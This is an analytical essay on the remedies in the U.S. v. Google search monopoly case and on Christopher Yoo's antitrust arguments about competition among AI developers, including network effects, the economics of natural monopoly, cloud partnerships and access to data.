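The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, the same month as the hearing. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results.

Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers more than $26 billion a year to make it the default search engine. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. Mehta found that the contracts were exclusive in practice and covered half of all American search queries. Search engines improve with data on what people search for and which results they choose. Better results attract more users, which brings in advertising money that can pay for more default contracts. Rivals without enough queries could not start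 this cycle. The payments also discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. Google could raise the prices of text ads, often by 5% to 15% at a time.

This is close to the kind of proof Yoo had demanded in his chapter. Eighteen scholars who opposed the government's remedies still thought it incomplete. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *Law & Economics Scholars Amicus to US District Court*, they pointed out that nobody had shown a rival would have reached a competitive size without the contracts. They also noted that Google leads on Windows computers, where Microsoft's browser uses Bing by default. That is good evidence that many people prefer Google, but it doesn't show how good Bing would have become with ten more years of queries from phones.

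### Why Google kept Chrome

The government asked Mehta to order the sale of Chrome, which accounts for about 20% of American searches. It also asked him to order the sale of Android if other remedies had not restored competition after five years. Mehta refused both requests in September 2025.

According to the Congressional Research Service, he reasoned that a more severe remedy needs stronger evidence that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. He found ample evidence that lawful conduct, including better search results and steady innovation, had also played an important part. He also found that the government had not shown that milder remedies would fail. Google's contracts had not closed Chrome to rivals, because Google owned it, and most of Chrome's users live outside the United States, the only country the case covered. He expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky,"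 since Chrome depends on Google's engineers and technical systems.

Yoo is not on the list of scholars who filed briefs in the appeal, so any comparison between the ruling and his testimony is an inference from what he said in 2020, not his own view of the case. The ruling fits well with his testimony on breakups. Mehta wanted proof linking the harm to the remedy, and he took seriously the practical difficulty of separating the businesses.

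Critics of the ruling object that Google broke the law and kept the assets that make it powerful. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the remedies do not match the severity of the offenses. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. He also criticizes the outcome of a separate advertising technology case, in which Judge Leonie Brinkema declined in September 2026 to break up Google. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counted this as the federal agencies' third failure in three attempts to break up a large technology company. The government has not appealed the decision on Chrome.

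### What Google has to share

Yoo's skepticism about compelled access fared worse. Google had proposed little more than an end to the exclusive terms in its contracts. Mehta decided that this would leave Google dominant, because it would keep the data and revenue it had gained illegally. His judgment lasts six years and includes these conduct remedies:

- Google may not make exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini app. It may still pay to be the default, in contracts of up to one year.
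- It must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain data from its search index, the database of web pages from which it draws results.
- It must share certain data about what users search for and click.
- It must supply those competitors with search results and text ads for five years. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries, and the limit then falls.

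The eighteen scholars had relied on *Trinko*, the 2004 decision that Spulber and Yoo discussed, to argue that forced sharing discourages investment and turns judges into central planners. *Trinko* concerned the duty to share of a company that had not otherwise broken antitrust law. Google had broken it, and Mehta treated some of its data as a product of the violation. The scholars replied that sharing raises the same practical problems whatever the legal reason for it. They are right, but their argument would let a company keep an illegally gained data advantage if the advantage was complicated enough.

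Mehta seems to have taken the investment problem seriously. A competitor must show that it plans to invest and compete, and the limit on its use of Google's results falls over time, which gives it a reason to build its own index. This partly answers Spulber and Yoo's worry that companies with cheap access to a network never build a second one. The one-time copy of index data is fairly simple to deliver and check. User data is harder to share because it raises privacy problems, and Mehta appointed a technical committee to help set standards.

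In October 2026, Google complained to the trial court that the Justice Department and the states were demanding more than the court had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Yoo's account of the AT&T decree suggests that disputes like this are likely. This one shows that supervision is burdensome, but it is too early to know whether the sharing will produce a better competitor.

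Brinkema also chose compelled access over a sale. The Department of Justice (2026) announced that her order requires close integration between Google's advertising products and those of its rivals. In both Google cases, the judges declined to break up the company but required it to work with competitors, which is roughly Hovenkamp's position.

### Payments and generative AI

In his 2024 ruling, Mehta found that AI had not yet lowered the barriers to entering the search market enough to matter. In his ruling a year later, he described generative AI products as a potential threat to Google's dominance. He therefore applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini and let AI companies that plan to compete in search qualify for Google's data and results.

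AI also made Mehta more willing to let Google keep paying for default placement, because AI companies had more money to compete with than existing search engines did. The government had asked for a near-total ban on those payments, but he feared that a ban would hurt browser developers and phone makers and might raise the price of phones. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, received over $400 million from Google in 2021, about 80% of its operating budget. Mehta could not predict that any of this harm would happen, but he thought the risk was reason enough to refuse the ban. He said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

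The refusal is the weakest part of the ruling. Mehta acknowledged that distributors would have an incentive to stay with Google because it can pay more. The earlier contracts had worked the same way. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) objects that he left in place the payment system his liability ruling had condemned. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v Google Amicus Brief*, from eight experts including Scott Morton, also calls for a stronger remedy.

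In its appeal, the Justice Department argues that a judge must first find a remedy that restores competition in the monopolized market, and may consider harm in other markets only when choosing between remedies that would do so. Yoo's precept about protecting consumers over competitors supports giving that harm more weight, since people who buy phones are consumers too. But people who search are also consumers, and they lose if no rival ever becomes good enough to challenge Google.

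The eighteen scholars drew a different lesson from AI, arguing that nobody knows what data a new search company will need in five or ten years, so an order to share today's data could discourage investment without helping anyone. The Justice Department worries more about delay. It says AI products may lose their chance to challenge Google while Google uses its monopoly profits to hold them back.

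### The appeals

Google appealed to the D.C. Circuit, which is also considering the FTC's case against Meta. In May 2026 Google asked the judges to reverse the finding of liability, arguing that it had "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square," according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation objects to the sharing requirements in particular, arguing that they have no causal connection to the violations (*WLF Asks DC Circuit to Reject Decree That Exceeds the Equitable Bounds*, 2026). The Justice Department answers that Mehta made detailed findings on causation and that Google has not challenged them.

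The Justice Department and the states cross-appealed in February 2026, seeking the payment ban. In October, both sides asked the court to hear oral argument as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins on liability, the data-sharing order would be overturned along with the rest of the judgment. If the government wins its cross-appeal, Google could lose the right to pay for default placement.

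## Concentration in AI: what Yoo has said and what his arguments imply, 2024 to 2026

Judge Mehta let Google keep paying for default placement partly because he expected AI companies to bid against it. That makes competition among AI companies important, but Yoo does not appear to have published a paper on it. Penn Carey Law's *Content Posted in 2024* (2024) includes an article he wrote with Josephine Wolff and William Lehr on the lessons of Europe's privacy law for AI policy. *Antitrust at a Crossroads* (Massarotto and Yoo, 2024) is about digital platforms. In *Ecosystems in Competition Law*, Yoo (2025) criticized the idea that a company's connected products form an "ecosystem" that needs its own antitrust theory, but he did not mention AI.

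He did discuss AI competition on a panel in Boulder, Colorado, on February 1, 2026, using many of the same arguments. Silicon Flatirons' *To Have and Have Not* (2026) is a transcript of the conference. Panel remarks are looser than an article, but he gave his own views on AI fairly directly.

### What Yoo has said about AI

Yoo thinks it is too early to write rules for the structure of the AI market. He pointed out that the first company in any new market has 100% of it, which means little if 95% of the eventual customers have yet to choose a product. He cares about what the market will look like when it matures, and he doubts that anyone knows. The panel treated OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the three leading frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Yoo said these three might go on competing, or smaller models built for one field, such as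 law, might take much of the business. He also said the investment might prove to be a bubble, because he doubted that subscriptions at $20 a month could pay for it.

Yoo liked much of what he saw. Investment was heavy, and OpenAI and Anthropic were new companies that had become enormous. He would like to have ten frontier developers but considers that unrealistic. He said research on pricing generally finds that customers gain most when a second and third competitor arrive. That is a reasonable answer to concern about having only three developers, but a finding about prices may not apply to innovation, which Yoo usually puts first. A fourth developer with an unusual idea could matter a lot even if it barely changed prices.

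Yoo's favorite example was Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. Nvidia made graphics chips for personal computers, a business he described as dying, and those chips happened to suit AI. He called this luck, which antitrust law does not punish. High profits attract competitors such as AMD, and a regulator who took the profits away would discourage those competitors. This argument explains how Nvidia got its position, but it doesn't establish whether Nvidia's later contracts are lawful, and Yoo did not claim that it did.

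Yoo compared a rule made in advance to a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, and ordinary antitrust law to an instruction to drive safely under the circumstances. A speed limit requires fewer trials, but someone has to know where to set it. He would accept advance rules when the technology is stable and the forbidden practice is so rarely useful that banning it would do little harm. He thinks AI does not meet those conditions yet, though it might later.

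A student asked what conduct would justify antitrust action against an AI company. Yoo cited the consumer welfare standard and gave the example of locking out companies that build products on top of a model. He would first check whether the market's structure made harm likely, and then whether a court could devise an effective remedy. He also said that catastrophic or irreversible harm can justify acting before the evidence is in, but he doubted that AI competition had reached that point, particularly when "no one's making money."

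A company that is losing money today may still cause lasting harm, since it may accept losses to win customers it expects to keep. Yoo argued for waiting because the market was immature, and that argument gets weaker as more customers settle on a supplier.

### The case for acting sooner

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman describe AI as a stack of layers, with chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, then models, and applications on top. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and everyone above depends on them. Narechania and Sitaraman propose rules like those for railroads and utilities, including separation between layers and a duty to serve customers on equal terms. In 2020, Yoo opposed similar rules for platforms.

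Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about 63% of global cloud capacity, and Nvidia has 85% of the market for the graphics chips used in data centers, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). The commentary argues that a newcomer could still enter social media, as TikTok did, but that an AI company can't start without computing power. This is a fair distinction, but a large share of the cloud or chip market does not show that a company is turning anyone away. The three cloud companies can also compete for an AI developer's business.

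On the Boulder panel, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator objected to counting competitors and wanted to know instead whether someone who found a better way to build models could enter the market. Exclusive contracts, scarce computing power and investments between companies could prevent that, and he worried that the contracts and investments would fix the market's structure before the technology had matured. Yoo's argument about growth is vulnerable to this objection, because a newcomer can't win customers who have not chosen yet if it can't get the chips to serve them.

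Elettra Bietti, a law professor at Northeastern University, feared that waiting would let established companies gain power faster than regulators could respond. Howard Shelanski, an antitrust scholar at Georgetown who disclosed paid legal work for OpenAI, took a position between hers and Yoo's. He thought nobody knew enough to call the market a triopoly, but he wanted regulators to examine the developers' supply contracts and access to data now. Such an investigation would commit the government to much less than a rule adopted in advance, and would produce the evidence Yoo wants.

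### Would network effects make AI models tip?

Yoo's 2020 chapter describes conditions that make a network's lead easier or harder to overcome. He mentioned some of them in Boulder, but applying each of them to AI models is an inference from his work.

Yoo thinks a large improvement in quality can overcome a lead in users. AI models improve quickly, and Harry Surden, the Colorado law professor who moderated the panel, noted that today's leading developers were not necessarily the leaders three or five years earlier. The competitive open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come largely from China, and Surden estimated that they were only three to four months behind the leaders.

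That lead is short compared with those of the companies in Yoo's chapter, though Surden did not say how he measured it. The estimate may also overstate the competition American developers face at home, where Shelanski warned that trade policy might limit Chinese models.

Market growth also favors newcomers, and Surden said that only a fraction of users had adopted AI by the time of the panel. The evidence on varied customer needs is mixed. Richard Whitt, a former Google policy official, told the panel that Google was building its model into all its products, OpenAI was turning to advertising, and Anthropic mostly served businesses. In an economic model by Farrell and Saloner that Yoo describes in the chapter, two groups of users choose different networks if each cares enough about its preferred design. Customers with different needs could likewise support different AI developers. But a general-purpose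 AI model is meant to serve everyone, and one that was best at everything would leave less room for specialists.

Multihoming looks easy for businesses. Ramzanali said that his friends at startups treat the leading models largely as commodities and design their software to switch when prices change by pennies. This is anecdotal evidence against lock-in. Switching may be harder for a person whose assistant has learned their habits and can access their email.

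Large customers can tip a market toward one competitor as well as keep it open to others. Apple's agreement to use Google's Gemini in Siri could tip the market as Walmart's choice of Blu-ray did. The deal would help competition if Google is behind in AI, as Yoo said people in Silicon Valley believed, and hurt competition if it extends Google's power in search.

These conditions suggest that network effects alone won't give one AI developer the whole market. Chatbot users gain little directly when a stranger starts using the same chatbot, so the kind of tipping that worried Facebook's critics was never very likely in AI.

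### The cost of building a model

Much of the worry about AI concerns cost, which Yoo's argument about network effects doesn't address. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by the economist Anton Korinek and the AI policy researcher Jai Vipra, found fierce competition among developers but warned that the market might still come to be dominated by one or a few of them. A developer has to pay for computing power, data and skilled staff before it sells anything. Serving each additional customer then costs much less, so the largest developer can spread its upfront costs over the most customers.

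Suppose developing a model costs $3 billion a year and serving one customer costs $100. With 100 million customers, a single developer spends $30 per customer on development, for a total of $130. If three developers split the market equally, each still spends $3 billion but has only a third of the customers, so development costs $90 per customer and the total rises to $190. Such a market is a natural monopoly because one developer can serve it at a lower cost than several can.

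Suppose the market grows to a billion customers. The cost per customer falls to $103 with one developer and $109 with three, so the advantage of size nearly disappears. But developers may respond to a bigger market by spending more on better models. If each has to spend $30 billion to keep up, the costs return to $130 and $190. Market growth weakens a natural monopoly only if the cost of staying competitive grows more slowly than the market.

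A single developer's lower costs would not necessarily benefit customers either. Without competitors, it might charge $240 a year ($20 a month) and keep the difference between price and cost. Competition among three developers could push the price toward $190 a year, even though they would waste money duplicating one another's work. Someone who believes that AI is a natural monopoly therefore has a reason to regulate prices or access, but not to welcome an unregulated monopoly.

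Yoo has only begun to answer this. His chapter remarks that varied tastes can let several firms survive even when average costs fall with size, as they can when there are network effects. In Boulder he mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as evidence that models may come to need less data and computing power. His 2025 article also cites Frédéric Jenny's point that a "fast follower" can let the first company take the risk and then copy what worked. If following is cheap, a second developer in the example above might need much less than $3 billion.

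This helps explain why open-weight models stay so close to the leading ones. But it may also make leading less profitable, and Yoo has reason to worry about that because he cares about dynamic efficiency. Rapid copying could discourage investment, as he fears forced sharing does, even without a court order.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib give the fullest reply on costs in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), which rejects the natural monopoly diagnosis. Yoo has not gone as far in anything he has said about AI. The market so far is consistent with their argument, since several developers have managed to pay for frontier models at the same time. It is less certain that they can keep doing so, since Ramzanali told the Boulder panel that the companies were collectively losing a great deal of money.

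### Cloud companies and their AI partners

Yoo has a more developed argument about cloud companies that build models or invest in companies that do. His chapter draws on the economist George Stigler, who thought that vertical integration follows a U shape over an industry's life. A young industry often needs inputs that nobody sells yet, so its companies make their own. Apple, for example, relied on its subsidiary Claris for the first generation of Macintosh software. As the industry grows, specialists take over that work. When it declines, the specialists leave and companies have to make the inputs themselves again.

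The chapter adds an argument about general-purpose technologies, which many other industries build on. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg showed that a company that develops such a technology can't collect payment for all the benefits it creates for other companies. It may therefore invest too little. If it also owns some of the products that depend on the technology, it keeps more of the benefit and has more reason to improve the technology. Yoo repeated this argument in Boulder and added that he didn't mean companies should be free to integrate forever.

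He also used business scholar David Teece's argument for forming partnerships early. Suppose a developer plans to spend $1 billion on a model that only one cloud company can run, and expects the model to bring in $1.5 billion. Before spending the money, the developer will reject any deal that leaves it less than $1 billion. After spending it, the developer would be better off accepting almost any payment than leaving the model unused. The cloud company could then demand nearly all of the $1.5 billion, so a sensible developer signs a contract before spending the money.

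Teece's argument fits AI better than Stigler's does. Cloud computing was already an established business when ChatGPT appeared, so developers could rent data centers instead of building their own. But they needed huge amounts of money and capacity before they had much revenue, and a partnership could supply both.

Barnett (2026) defends these partnerships in *A 'Minority Report' on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, with particular attention to Microsoft and OpenAI. Barnett sees an efficient division of labor in which the platforms supply capital and computing infrastructure and the developers concentrate on innovation. Barnett argues that preemptive regulation would put this division of labor at risk.

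The opposing worry is foreclosure, in which a cloud company with a stake in one AI developer could give that developer's rivals worse terms or keep the developer from buying computing power elsewhere. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) cites an October 2025 class action against Microsoft, in which AI users alleged that the company's partnership with OpenAI restrained competition.

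Both accounts of the partnership could be true, because a contract that was necessary when OpenAI was small might later keep competitors out. Shelanski noted that the financial relationship between the two companies had changed dramatically. It would help to know how exclusive the terms were, how long they lasted and whether other developers could get enough computing power elsewhere. Yoo said in Boulder that exclusive contracts can help or harm consumers and that someone has to examine the facts, so his position favors neither account in advance.

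### Should AI developers have to serve their rivals?

Ramzanali and a coauthor have proposed "AI neutrality," a rule that a developer must treat similar customers, including its own products, alike. He used Windsurf, a coding-tool company whose default model was Anthropic's Claude, to illustrate the problem. After Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. By Ramzanali's account, an Anthropic executive said Anthropic did not want to support a competitor. Anthropic was also developing its own coding tool, Claude Code.

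Yoo answered that integration has benefits, that several developers compete to supply models, and that forced access is hard to administer. He cited delays under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for large platforms in advance. He said access orders work best when a network is largely finished, but AI is still changing. Regulators may preserve a bad design if they set a standard interface before the industry has found a good one.

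Yoo's worry about interfaces seems overstated for this proposal. Anthropic already sold access to Claude through an interface that Windsurf was using, so a rule against cutting off a customer would not require a new interface. A developer that gave rivals slower service or later access to new models would be harder to detect than one that cut them off.

Yoo's old argument that forced access discourages companies from building alternatives, which he repeated in his 2025 article, is more persuasive. A coding company that loses access to Claude has a strong reason to support another model, and guaranteed access would weaken that reason. The argument holds only while good alternatives exist. The Windsurf episode is a weak case for regulation in a market with several comparable models, but the same conduct would be much more serious if the company's model had no comparable rival.

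### What user data is worth

Google, Meta and Apple have data that AI developers without a large platform lack. Yoo doubted that data had given anyone a monopoly, because developers trained the early models largely on text from the public internet. He added that no other source of comparable size remained, and that newer methods might rely on smaller amounts of better data.

This helps explain how OpenAI and Anthropic could enter, but running out of public data could also favor the platforms. If everyone has already used the same public text, private data becomes one of the few ways to do better. Shelanski asked whether YouTube gives Google an advantage in training on video. Bietti said that Google was using Gmail data to train Gemini and that Meta was using data from Messenger and Instagram. She also said that Apple would share Siri-related data with Google under their agreement.

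None of them showed how much better this data made a model. In the search case, user data helped Google keep its lead. AI developers can learn from their users too, so a popular assistant might improve faster and attract still more users. That would be a network effect of the kind Yoo studied, working through product quality instead of contacts with other people. How much it would protect the leading developer depends on how soon additional data stops improving the model.

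OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without owning a search engine, a phone operating system or a social network, so a developer evidently did not need any of these. Private data may matter more for a personal assistant, which is more useful if it can read its user's email and calendar. A company that already holds this data has an advantage in offering one, even if its model is no better than anyone else's.
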